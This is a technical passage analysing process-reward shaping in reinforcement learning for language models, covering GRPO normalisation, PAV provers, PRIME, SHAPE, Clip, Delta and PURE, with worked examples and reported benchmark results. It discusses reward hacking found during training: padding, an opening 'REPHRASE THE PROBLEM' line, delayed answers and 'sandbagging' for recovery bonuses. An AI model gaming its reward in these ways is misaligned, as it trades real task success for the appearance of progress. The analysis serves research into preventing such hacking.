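Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without a value network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and gives response i the weight

(r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r_i is the response's total reward. Every token in the response gets this same weight.

If the totals include correct shaping, GRPO removes it, and the weights are the same as with the success reward alone. Each total is R − αp_0, and αp_0 is the same across the group, so subtracting the group's mean cancels it and the standard deviation doesn't depend on it. Process scores therefore have an effect only if they enter step by step.

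The step-by-step rule in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step rewards before adding them up. For a response with K steps, this subtracts the mean step reward K times, so the response's length affects the sum again. The table shows the weight on the first step of each pen solution when the three solutions form a group, with α = 1 and correct shaping.

| How the rewards enter | A, concise | B, padded | C, long and wrong |
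|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Shaped totals, normalised | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| All step rewards normalised together, then summed | 3.13 | 2.31 | −5.44 |
| Outcome and process rewards normalised apart, then summed | −0.31 | 0.91 | −0.60 |

In the third row, the success reward is part of the last step's reward, R − p_{K−1}. The mean step reward is slightly positive, so subtracting it penalizes each extra step, and the padded solution gets less weight. The mean is positive only if the group's success rate is above p_0, and it is negative if the rate is below p_0. With two more copies of solution C in the group, the success rate drops to 40%, and subtracting the now negative mean adds a small bonus to every step. Solution B's weight is then 3.88 and solution A's is 3.51, so padding is rewarded on questions that are harder than the PRM expects.

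Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, call this a "cumulative trap". They write that GRPO's sum of later rewards leads to either longer responses or less exploration, depending on the sign of the process signal.

In the fourth row, the developer normalises the process rewards separately. With correct shaping, these rewards add up to −p_0 for every solution, so their mean is negative whenever p_0 is positive, and subtracting it adds a bonus to each step. The process rewards alone now favour solution C most because it is the longest. With the outcome weights added, the padded solution beats the concise one by 1.2.

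Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend normalising outcome, process and format rewards separately, arguing that they distort one another when a group normalises them together. This is a reasonable concern, since a response may have dozens of small process rewards but only one outcome reward, so the process rewards largely determine the mean and standard deviation. Their method also replaces the sum with an average over the response's length, which removes the per-step bonus. They report higher single-attempt accuracy than the corresponding GRPO baseline in every setting they tested, including mathematics and questions that require several facts. Their aim is a better training signal, and averaging over length gives up policy invariance, which depends on terms cancelling in the sum.

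Normalising the outcome and process rewards separately also removes the effect of α, because dividing the process rewards by their own standard deviation cancels any constant factor. Suppose the code leaves the final scores in place, and a group has a right answer scored 0.50 and a wrong one scored 0.52. The outcome weights are 1 and −1. The process weights are −1 and 1, even though the scores barely differ, so both answers get a total weight of zero. Adding the rewards before normalising would give the right answer a weight of 1. *TACO* avoids this cancellation by multiplying the process part by 0.15 after normalising it, which would make the weights in this example 0.85 and −0.85.

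To preserve the cancelling sum, a developer should add up the outcome and shaping rewards from each step onward before subtracting anything. The developer can then subtract a single baseline from every sum and divide the results by one standard deviation for the whole group. Dividing by a common number doesn't change the order within the group. It does change how much each question counts, but GRPO also changes this when the reward is unshaped.

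The versions of GRPO in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* and in the Lean work also average over the tokens of each response. When a wrong answer has a negative weight, a longer answer spreads that weight over more tokens, so each token is penalized less. Length can therefore affect training under GRPO even when the shaping rewards cancel perfectly.

### How recent papers apply the theorem

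The process reward in *TACO* compares a model's answers before and after it uses a tool, in this case code that can enlarge part of an image. An answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the reward is the score after using the tool minus the score before.

The appendix states the theorem correctly, including the condition that the potential is zero at the end. A complete shaping sum would have three parts: the change in potential from the question to just before the tool use, the change during the tool use, and the final return to zero. But *TACO* includes only the second in its reward. A response that is right both before and after the tool use gets 0, while one that goes from wrong to right gets 2, even though both end with the right answer. A language model could therefore gain by holding back its answer until after the tool use. The paper proves only that the model can't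 gain by writing its answer early, since that raises the scores before and after the tool use equally.

*TACO* also switches the process reward off when the difference is negative. This is less dangerous than in the example with repeated doubts, because it measures one difference across all the tool use in a response. A separate rule directs the outcome penalty to the code and the reasoning after it. The paper does not claim a full guarantee, both because of the normalisation and because the answers before and after tool use only approximate the value of a state.

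The experiments somewhat support rewarding the difference between the two scores. When the team rewarded their sum instead, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. In that run, the reward for correct answers rose fastest at first but ended below that of standard GRPO. When the team rewarded the difference, responses became shorter during training, so the model apparently didn't learn to use tools needlessly.

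*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* makes a weaker claim. Every step of a successful proof gets a reward of 1, and the steps of a failed proof get the small penalties described above. The appendix shows that these rewards can be written as differences of a potential, by starting from zero at the end of a proof and working backwards. This works for any rewards, including summed process scores. But a potential must assign one number to each state, and working backwards gives the pen question a potential of −3.3 for solution A, whose scores add up to 3.3, and −8.7 for solution B.

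The method also rewards each step without adding later rewards, so there is no sum in which potentials could cancel. According to the paper, the method has no formal guarantee, and the theorem serves only to explain the design. The method solved 57.1% of the problems in the MiniF2F test set with 32 attempts each, compared with 55.7% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. On ProofNet, a second benchmark, it scored 1.2 points higher than GRPO with 32 attempts and the same with 64. These gains are small, given standard deviations of up to one point. A version that did add later rewards solved 55.3% of the MiniF2F problems.

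*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, by contrast, claims full policy invariance. Its reward model compares complete reasoning traces and prefers those that are well organised and free of repetition. If q is a trace's score after a sigmoid, the altered reward is

R(1 − α + αq)

With α = 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1.0. Suppose a correct solution A has q = 0.9 and its padded version B has q = 0.4. A then earns 0.98 and B earns 0.88. Always writing A and always writing B are both optimal under the success reward alone, but always writing B is no longer optimal under the altered reward, so the set of optimal policies has changed.

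The proof fails in two places. It defines the potential of a prefix as its quality score if the eventual answer is right and zero otherwise. But the same opening line can lead to a right answer in one response and a wrong one in another, so this potential isn't a function of the state. The proof also lets the finished response keep its potential, which becomes the bonus and would disappear if the final potential were set to zero.

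A weaker guarantee does hold, because every right answer earns more than any wrong one. A model that could maximise the altered reward perfectly would also maximise the success reward. Real models can't, and the two rewards may rank their policies differently. A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average q of 0.2 earns 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756, which is less than the 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 earned by one that is right 80% of the time with an average q of 0.9.

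In practice, accuracy was higher with the altered reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 24.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.4% after training on the success reward, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.0%, compared with 44.0%. The bonus is meant to make the model prefer better reasoning among right answers, so it is better described as a change of objective, with some protection for accuracy because wrong answers receive nothing.

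### A checklist for training

1. Choose one version of the PRM for each group of responses, and score the bare question once with it.
2. Apply any clipping or rescaling to the scores themselves. Keep α at 1 or below, so that the last step of a right answer never gets a negative reward.
3. Take γ from the training algorithm's settings and use the same value in the shaping term.
4. Set the potential to zero wherever a response ends, including at the token limit and after an empty answer. Give checker timeouts the same rewards as other failures.
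5. Store one score for each prefix and use it both on arrival and on departure. Keep negative differences at full size.
6. Before any normalisation, check that the discounted shaping rewards add up to −αp_0 for every response to the same question. Include a cut-off response, a padded one and one that retracts a mistake.
7. Combine the outcome and shaping rewards and sum them from each step onward before subtracting a group mean. If the algorithm normalises each stream separately, set the process weight afterwards and test whether added padding raises a response's weight.
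8. If right answers should differ in reward because of their length or style, add that preference openly to the objective and measure its effect on accuracy.

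## What process scores can add to learning

Correct shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so its only possible benefit is faster learning. Whether it speeds up learning depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into weights on individual steps. With some common settings, the process scores have no effect on the expected update.

### The score as a baseline

Take γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end. The shaped return-to-go from step k is

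α(p_k − p_{k−1}) + … + α(p_{K−1} − p_{K−2}) + (R − αp_{K−1}) = R − αp_{k−1}

All the scores from step k onward cancel, leaving the success reward R minus a number that depends only on the prefix before step k. That number is a baseline, so a policy gradient that uses these full returns has the same expected direction as one that uses R alone.

The weight on step k doesn't include p_k, so the PRM's score for a step doesn't affect whether training reinforces that step. In solution C, the first line raised the score from 0.5 to 0.6 but gets a weight of −0.5. The other twelve lines, including both the harmless arithmetic and the wrong final answer, get −0.6 each.

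The scores can still make the gradient more or less noisy. If the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability V and the baseline there is b, the average squared weight is

E[(R − b)²] = V(1 − V) + (V − b)²

At V = 0.9, the average squared weight is 0.9 without a baseline and 0.09 with an accurate one. A bad baseline can be worse than none. Where V = 0.1, hard labels from eight continuations give an average score of 0.57. Using that score as the baseline raises the average squared weight from 0.10 to 0.31. A large α has a similar effect. With V = 0.9, an exact score and α = 3, the baseline is 2.7 and the average squared weight is 3.33.

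Many algorithms already have a baseline. If PPO's value network learns the shaped returns accurately, it predicts V − αp_{k−1}. Subtracting this from the shaped return, R − αp_{k−1}, gives R − V, the same weight as without shaping. The scores then help only while the network is inaccurate, by serving as a starting guess, as in Wiewiora's account of Q-learning.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, tested a process model as a baseline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming for 240 steps. Its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 36.0% with no baseline, 35.8% with a learned value network as the baseline, and 36.6% with the process model's scores. These small differences fit the calculation, since none of the three options changes the expected gradient.

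### Trusting the score instead of the sampled future

A larger gain is possible if the algorithm uses the score after a step as a forecast of the outcome instead of waiting for R. The weight on step k is then p_k − p_{k−1}. If a step raises the true chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, its weight with full returns is 0.4 when the solution succeeds and −0.6 when it fails, which averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With exact scores, the weight is always 0.2.

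Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, covers both choices and everything between them. It starts from the one-step error

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_k) − V(s_{k−1})

and gives step k the weight

δ_k + γλ δ_{k+1} + (γλ)² δ_{k+2} + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If process scores supply V and γ = 1, the errors are the shaping rewards at α = 1. At λ = 1 they add up to R − p_{k−1}, and at λ = 0 only p_k − p_{k−1} is left. The table shows the weights for five steps from the pen solutions.

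| Step | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, line 2, a useful step | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| B, line 4, the first restatement | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| C, line 1, a useful step | −0.50 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| C, line 7, aimless | −0.60 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| C, line 13, the wrong answer | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Lowering λ concentrates the blame for solution C on its last line and removes the reward for the restatement in solution B. It also lets the algorithm learn from questions where every sampled answer is wrong, because some steps in those answers still raised the score.

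Lowering λ can introduce bias. A wrong score is only a poor baseline at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it directly determines what training reinforces. If the scores are exact values for the current policy, their differences are correct on average. If the scores come from another completer, their differences measure that completer's progress.

Suppose the language model can start the pen problem by counting sets of three or by working out the price of one pen as a fraction. It succeeds 70% of the time after starting with sets and 20% after starting with fractions. The completer is better at fractions, and succeeds 60% of the time after starting with sets and 90% after starting with fractions. One-step credit then favours fractions, which the language model usually gets wrong, whereas full returns would favour sets. The same bias develops during a run if the policy changes while the PRM stays frozen.

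### Measuring progress with a different policy

Setlur and colleagues turn this mismatch into a method. They call the policy whose success they measure the prover, written μ here, and they choose a prover that differs from the policy π in training. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) is a PRM that predicts how much a step raises or lowers the prover's chance of success. The weight on a step is

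Q_π(s, a) + α · Adv_μ(s, a)

where the sampled outcome R supplies the estimate of Q_π. The outcome term keeps the policy's own success in the objective, and the prover's term gives credit to individual steps.

If the prover is the policy itself, the process term adds nothing. Since Adv_π = Q_π − V_π, the weight becomes

(1 + α) Q_π(s, a) − α V_π(s)

The last term is a baseline, so the expected update points in the same direction as in outcome training and is 1 + α times as long. Setlur and colleagues apply this argument to VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues that estimates the policy's own advantages from fresh continuations. The argument covers only the average update, so VinePPO can still learn faster if its many continuations make each update less noisy.

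A different prover can help when the policy is weak. If the policy fails from nearly every prefix, its own advantages are all close to zero and don't distinguish a good line from a bad one. A somewhat stronger prover may finish correctly after the good line and fail after the bad one. A very strong prover is uninformative because it recovers from the bad line, as is a very weak one, which fails after both.

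Setlur and colleagues build provers of different strengths by giving the policy K attempts and a perfect checker, so the hard-label formula 1 − (1 − Q)^K applies. Take two lines after which the policy succeeds 10% and 30% of the time:

| Attempts K | Prover's success after the weaker line | After the better line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
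| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In tests where a PAV guided a search over solutions from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, 4 attempts worked better than 2 or 32. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was a more useful prover than the 27-billion one for improving the 27-billion model's own search.

The same pattern appeared in a toy task where a small network has to produce a sequence containing five hidden tokens in the right order. With a prover of suitable strength and nearly exact advantages, the policy reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 training iterations, compared with more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong brought no benefit.

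### How far the prover has to agree with the policy

Setlur and colleagues also give a theoretical condition for a useful prover. Their theorem states that one small update raises the policy's success by at least an amount proportional to

Var[Adv_μ] + E[Adv_μ · Adv_π]

Both terms average over the steps that the policy would write and then over prefixes. The variance is large when those steps differ widely in value under the prover. The product is positive when steps with higher value under the prover also tend to have higher value under the policy. The proof assumes that the values are exact and that the probability of each step at each prefix can be adjusted separately.

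The form of this bound is doubtful. In the proof in the preprint by Setlur and colleagues, the difference between the new policy and the old one changes sign from one line to the next. For a small update, the change in success is, by direct calculation, proportional to

E[Adv_π²] + α · E[Adv_μ · Adv_π]

Here the prover's ability to tell steps apart helps only to the extent that the prover agrees with the policy. Suppose two next lines are equally likely. The policy succeeds 60% of the time after the first and 40% after the second, while the prover succeeds 10% and 90% of the time. The theorem's expression at this prefix is positive, 0.16 − 0.04. But at α = 1 the update makes the line that is worse for the policy more likely, and the direct calculation gives a negative value, 0.01 − 0.04. The advice to look for a prover that separates steps and roughly agrees with the policy still stands.

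A developer can check this agreement before training. For a few hundred prefixes, they can sample several next steps from the policy, estimate both models' success after each step, and see whether the two sets of estimates rise and fall together.

### Why each step gets only its own advantage

In Setlur and colleagues' gradient, the prover's term for step k contains the advantage of that step and none of the later ones. This matters because the sum would undo the method. The prover's value for a finished solution is simply R, so its advantages from step k onward add up to R − V_μ(s_{k−1}). The weight on the step would then be

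(1 + α)R − αV_μ(s_{k−1})

which is outcome training with a baseline again.

Crediting each step separately also removes the incentive to pad. A restatement doesn't change the prover's chance of success, so its advantage is about zero. The language model can't gain by raising a doubt and then withdrawing it either, because the weight on the doubtful line is negative and doesn't include the later recovery.

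However, the method gives up strict policy invariance, because the update no longer depends only on the success rate. In the example with sets and fractions, apart from a constant, counting sets has a weight of 0.7 + 0.6α and using fractions has a weight of 0.2 + 0.9α. When α is above about 1.7, the update favours fractions. This may help if practice makes the language model better at fractions, but it lowers success at first, and nothing guarantees a later gain. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they want the policy to explore steps that outcome training would rarely reinforce.

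### Training Gemma 2 with process advantages

The main reinforcement learning experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Setlur and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on example solutions and then on its own correct ones. They then compared further training on the outcome reward alone with further training on the outcome reward plus PAV scores, with α = 5 for the smaller model and α = 3 for the larger.

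With PAVs, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Both ended more than 7 points higher than with outcome training. They also matched the accuracy of outcome training with 6 times fewer training samples according to the conference paper, and 5 to 6 times fewer according to the preprint. Most values of α between 0.5 and 6 brought some improvement.

The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though the policies overtook it within a few updates. The PAVs stayed fixed and continued to help. This is good evidence that a prover needn't be stronger than the policy.

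Training with PAVs also kept the model's solutions more varied. When Setlur and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem from the smaller model, the chance that at least one was right was more than 7 percentage points higher after PAV training than after outcome training. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. Outcome training lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, including useful ones, whereas a positive advantage can keep the model sampling a useful step.

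The sample-efficiency figure doesn't include the computation used to train the PAV. For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues scored more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 continuations each, or about 6 million in total. The smaller model's reinforcement learning run had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions. A developer who can't reuse the PAV across several runs may therefore save little computation overall. Solutions were also limited to 512 tokens, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on long reasoning.

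In several further runs, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage Adv_μ with its action value Q_μ, and the results were similar each time. The policy learned to open its answers with a trivial line such as "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and training didn't recover. In one example, it then gave −2 as the value of an expression that equals −12. A strong prover can solve the problem just as well after the rephrasing, so the useless line gets a high Q_μ but an advantage near zero.

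This failure differs from the one that summing scores causes. Q_μ and Adv_μ differ only by V_μ(s), which doesn't depend on the step, so they give the same expected gradient when each step is credited separately. Setlur and colleagues attribute the practical difference to noise. Without V_μ(s) as a baseline, nearly every step the policy generates gets a positive weight, and a harmless opening that appears early in training can dominate before the policy has sampled enough alternatives.

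### Charging for length

One-step credit gives padding nothing but doesn't penalise it. *SHAPE* adds a charge. It divides a solution into segments at points where the language model is uncertain about the next token, and gives segment k the weight

R + α(γ_k Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}))

The discount γ_k falls in a straight line from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for one that reaches a chosen reference length, and stays at 0.9 beyond it. Rearranging the bracket shows what this does:

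γ_k Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}) = [Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1})] − (1 − γ_k) Φ(s_k)

The first part is progress and the second is a penalty for length, which the paper calls a "reasoning tax". With the experiments' α of 0.3, a restatement of full reference length at a potential of 0.9 loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. At a potential of 0.1, the same text would lose only 0.003. The penalty is deliberately small at low potential to leave room for exploration while the answer is still far off. But this also means that it barely penalizes rambling in a solution that is making no progress, so only the outcome reward discourages it there.

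The potential in *SHAPE* is an example of a weak prover. To estimate Φ, *SHAPE* stops the language model at the end of a segment and has it answer several times, each within about 16 tokens. Φ is the chance of a correct answer if the model has to stop reasoning at that point. A full continuation would succeed from many early prefixes and give them similar scores, whereas an immediate answer succeeds only once most of the reasoning is done.

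The paper compares its method with GRPO and Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), a 2025 method by Qu and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens per answer.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
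| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

SHAPE was more accurate than GRPO with all three models and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. The length penalty may not explain all of these gains, because SHAPE also gives more weight to tokens the model was uncertain about.

*SHAPE* gives MRT's weight as R + α(R − Φ(s_{k−1})) and warns that it rewards "sandbagging", in which a model enters a bad position to earn a bonus for recovering. But this weight is again (1 + α)R minus a baseline, so on average it rewards detours no more than outcome training does. MRT's accuracy fits this, since it matches GRPO's on two of the three models. However, MRT's answers were 14% to 24% shorter, which a change of baseline doesn't explain, so noise in the estimates or some other part of the implementation probably contributes.

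### Log-ratios as process rewards

The process model that Cui and colleagues tested as a baseline is an implicit PRM, a type that needs no step labels. It consists of two language models, a trained one, π_φ, and a fixed reference, π_ref. Its score for a whole response y is

r_φ(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a scaling constant. Developers train π_φ so that this score predicts whether the answer is right, as they would train an outcome reward model. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Each token t therefore has its own reward:

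r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)]

These rewards can be added because each is the difference between two successive prefix scores, r_t = v_t − v_{t−1}, where v_t is the running total after token t. The total for a finished response is r_φ(y), however many tokens it has. A restatement adds nothing if both models assign it the same probability. When the reference model writes the text, the average reward per token is zero or negative, so length alone brings no bonus.

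The running total also has a meaning as a forecast. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the method, shows that it is a kind of action value:

v_t = β log E[exp(r_φ(y) / β)]

where the average is over continuations written by the reference model. The exponential gives good outcomes far more weight than an ordinary average would. Suppose one continuation in ten is right, and right answers score 1 point more than wrong ones. With β = 0.05, the value that Cui and colleagues use, the prefix scores 0.885 points above a wrong answer, whereas an ordinary average would put it 0.1 above. Like a hard label, the score is closer to asking whether success is possible than how likely it is.

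This derivation holds exactly for any r_φ the model learns, but it doesn't make the prefix scores accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that training fits only the score of the complete response, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of prefixes. A model could predict outcomes well and still assign credit to the wrong tokens.

### PRIME's comparison of reward and value

PRIME, a training method from Cui and colleagues, samples responses in each round, checks the answers, updates the implicit PRM on the results, and then trains the policy on the outcome and process rewards together. Updating the PRM was essential because a fixed PRM became less accurate as the policy changed, while an updated one became more accurate, even though it started as an untrained copy of the policy.

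Their comparison of the two uses kept the algorithm simple, with γ = 1 and no normalisation:

| Weight on token t | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| R | 36.0 |
| R minus a learned value | 35.8 |
| R − v_{t−1}, the implicit PRM as a value | 36.6 |
| R + r_t + … + r_T, the implicit PRM as a reward | 37.8 |

They conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. The advantage looks real but modest. The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Excluding AIME 2024 widens the gap between the last two rows from 1.2 to 2.9 points.

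But the comparison doesn't show that token-level credit caused the gain. The rewards from token t to the end add up to r_φ(y) − v_{t−1}, so the last row's weight is

R + r_φ(y) − v_{t−1}

This weight differs from the one in the row above only by r_φ(y), the score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. The benefit apparently came from an extra outcome score from a continually updated model. Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from adding an outcome score, but theirs came from a fixed model. A graded score may help by favouring right answers that resemble other right answers over ones reached by luck.

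Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME as potential-based shaping and state that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The process rewards are differences in potential, but the final potential is r_φ(y) instead of zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The process rewards increase the total reward for a wrong response that the PRM scores highly, and frequent PRM updates are the main protection against this.

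The gain was larger with PRIME's default form, which uses a leave-one-out baseline. After 240 steps, average accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for the outcome reward alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it needed about half the time. However, this version subtracts an average process reward at every token before summing, so the length of a response can again affect its weight.

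PRIME is also much faster than estimating advantages from fresh continuations, as VinePPO does. Over 96 steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4% on a set of MATH problems, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that act over many turns. It trains the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the better attempt gets the higher sum of step log-ratios. Unlike PRIME, this method doesn't require an outcome that is simply right or wrong.

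### When a log-ratio is an advantage

Log-ratios have another link to advantages, through the penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference model. If π* is the policy that best balances reward against this penalty, with weight β, then

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where both values include the penalty on later steps. The log-ratio of the optimal policy is thus exactly an advantage. Cui and colleagues point out that their implicit PRM doesn't rest on this result, because π_φ is a model of outcomes and not an optimal policy.

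The log-ratio of a policy still in training has a different role. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, work out how the penalty itself should be spread over tokens. GRPO usually charges each token only for its own departure from the reference model. But an early token also determines which prefixes follow and how far the policy departs from the reference there. The correct weight on token i is

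(GRPO weight) − β × (sum of log [π / π_ref] from token i to the end)

The minus sign makes these log-ratios a cost, whereas PRIME's are rewards. The correction needs no PRM and no extra continuations.

The developer has to subtract the penalty after GRPO has normalised the rewards. For 0-or-1 rewards, normalising multiplies the effect of success by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the question. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. If the developer subtracts the penalty before normalising, GRPO rescales the penalty too and applies it equally to every token in the response.

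Yao and colleagues report that the correction raised the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts in their main large-model setting, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The policy also drifted less from the reference model and kept its outputs more varied than with the usual penalty. But these log-ratios measure departure from the reference model, so a developer can't use them to judge whether a step brought the answer closer.

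## Other rules that stop padding from paying

With potential-based shaping, the process rewards add up to the same number for every solution to a question. Several research groups have tried other ways to limit the reward a language model can get from process scores. Most of these rules stop a padded solution from receiving much more reward than a concise one, but they differ in what they preserve and in how a model can exploit them. The totals below include the success reward R and use α = 1 unless stated otherwise.

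### Clip: no reward above a threshold

After their run with summed process scores collapsed, Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, sets a threshold η and gives step k the process reward

min(p_k − η, 0)

A step that scores η or more gets zero, and a step below η gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. With η = 0.7, solution A loses 0.1 on its first line and nothing after that, so its total is 0.9. Solution B also gets 0.9, because its restatements all score above η, so they add nothing. Solution C loses 0.1 on each of its twelve aimless lines and 0.7 on the wrong answer, for a total of −1.9.

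Clip gives no step a positive reward, so the total never exceeds R and padding can't raise it. When Gao's team lengthened correct solutions by hand, longer repetitions led to lower returns.

But a model can also raise its total by writing fewer low-scoring lines, and this can change which policies are best. If the scores are forecasts, a low score may only mean that the question is hard. A correct solution that needs 18 lines at 0.6 before the right answer earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while a wrong answer given in a single line at 0.0 earns −0.7. With the penalties weighted by α = 0.2, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the correct solution would need 58 lines at 0.6 to earn less than the wrong answer, so the problem mainly affects long reasoning. A model can also merge its lines. Putting twelve lines at 0.6 into one paragraph cuts the unweighted penalty from 1.2 to 0.1 if the score stays the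 same.

Clip makes more sense for correctness scores, because the threshold separates the steps an annotator would probably accept from the rest, however hard the question is.

### Delta: each score minus the next one

The second remedy, Delta, gives a step its own score minus the score of the step after it:

- p_k − p_{k+1} for every step before the second-last
- p_{K−1} for the second-last step
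- 0 for the last step

This reverses the order of subtraction in potential-based shaping. The four lines of solution A get −0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0. The first line's reward is negative because the second line scored higher.

The scores again cancel in the sum. For any step before the last, the return-to-go is

α[(p_k − p_{k+1}) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1}] + R = αp_k + R

and for the last step it is R. The whole solution earns αp_1 + R, which is 1.6 for solution A, 1.6 for B and 0.6 for C. Padding after the first line doesn't change this total, and the process part can't exceed α.

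With potential-based shaping, the return-to-go is R − αp_{k−1}, so the score acts only as a baseline. Delta's return-to-go, αp_k + R, includes the score of the chosen step, so training favours steps with high scores. If the scores are forecasts of a completer's success, Delta is close to the variant in which Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's action value Q_μ, and their model learned to open with trivial lines.

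Delta's total isn't policy-invariant either, because it still includes the first score. A policy that opens with a line scored 0.9 and succeeds 60% of the time averages 1.5, which is more than the 1.3 averaged by a policy that opens with a line scored 0.5 and succeeds 80% of the time.

The missing score on the last step causes another problem. Suppose the model has written the first three lines of the pen solution. If it writes the right answer next, that line has a weight of R = 1. If it writes a restatement first and then the right answer, the restatement has a weight of 1 + 0.9α, which is 0.18 higher at α = 0.2. Both choices start from the same prefix and share a baseline, so a policy gradient with full returns favours the restatement. Training therefore pushes the model to delay its answer, even though the two finished solutions have equal totals.

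Gao and colleagues also applied Clip and then Delta. The clipped scores are never positive, so a restatement no longer gets more weight than the answer. With η = 0.7, both have a weight of 1 in this example. The totals are 0.9 for solutions A and B and −0.1 for C.

### Do Clip and Delta improve on the success reward?

The table shows accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct after five epochs, in the same experiment in which plain summing cut greedy accuracy to 11.16%.

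| Training reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success reward + Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

These results leave little doubt that both rules prevent the collapse, but they are much weaker evidence that process scores help. Delta's lead of 0.10 points in greedy accuracy is five of the 5,000 test problems, and Clip alone did slightly worse than the success reward. The largest gain, 0.86 points, is only a little more than the standard error of about 0.65 points from the finite test set. Changing the batch size with the success reward alone moved greedy accuracy between 29.00% and 30.66%.

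Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison between the success reward and the combined rule on five more Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the combined rule changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with gains in five. Sampled accuracy rose in all six, by 0.41 to 1.84 points, so the combined rule probably has a small benefit for sampled answers. A model can gain in sampled accuracy by becoming more consistent, even if its most likely answer to each question stays the same.

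### The lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum in a method called PURE. They start from the common practice of ranking finished solutions by their worst step. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w has a return of p_w, and every later step has a return of 0.

To get these returns from ordinary training code, they transform the process rewards. Step k gets

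p_k · exp(−p_k/T) / [exp(−p_1/T) + … + exp(−p_K/T)]

The fraction gives the lowest scores most of the weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its whole score and all the others get zero, so the usual sum of later rewards equals the minimum score. In this limit, the totals are 1.6 for solutions A and B and 0 for C.

At the temperature Cheng's team used, T = 0.1, padding still raises the process part slightly, from 0.64 for solution A to 0.69 for solution B, because each restatement at 0.9 takes some weight away from the first line's 0.6. A hundred restatements would raise it to 0.85. The process part can never exceed the highest step score, so padding is far less dangerous here than with summing. A lower temperature would reduce the effect, but in a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 42.8% at T = 0.01 and 45.6% at T = 0.1.

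Their PRM was trained on PRM800K's human labels and gives wrong steps negative scores. Even so, both runs that used sums collapsed at training step 25, although one used some checked answers as well as process scores. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

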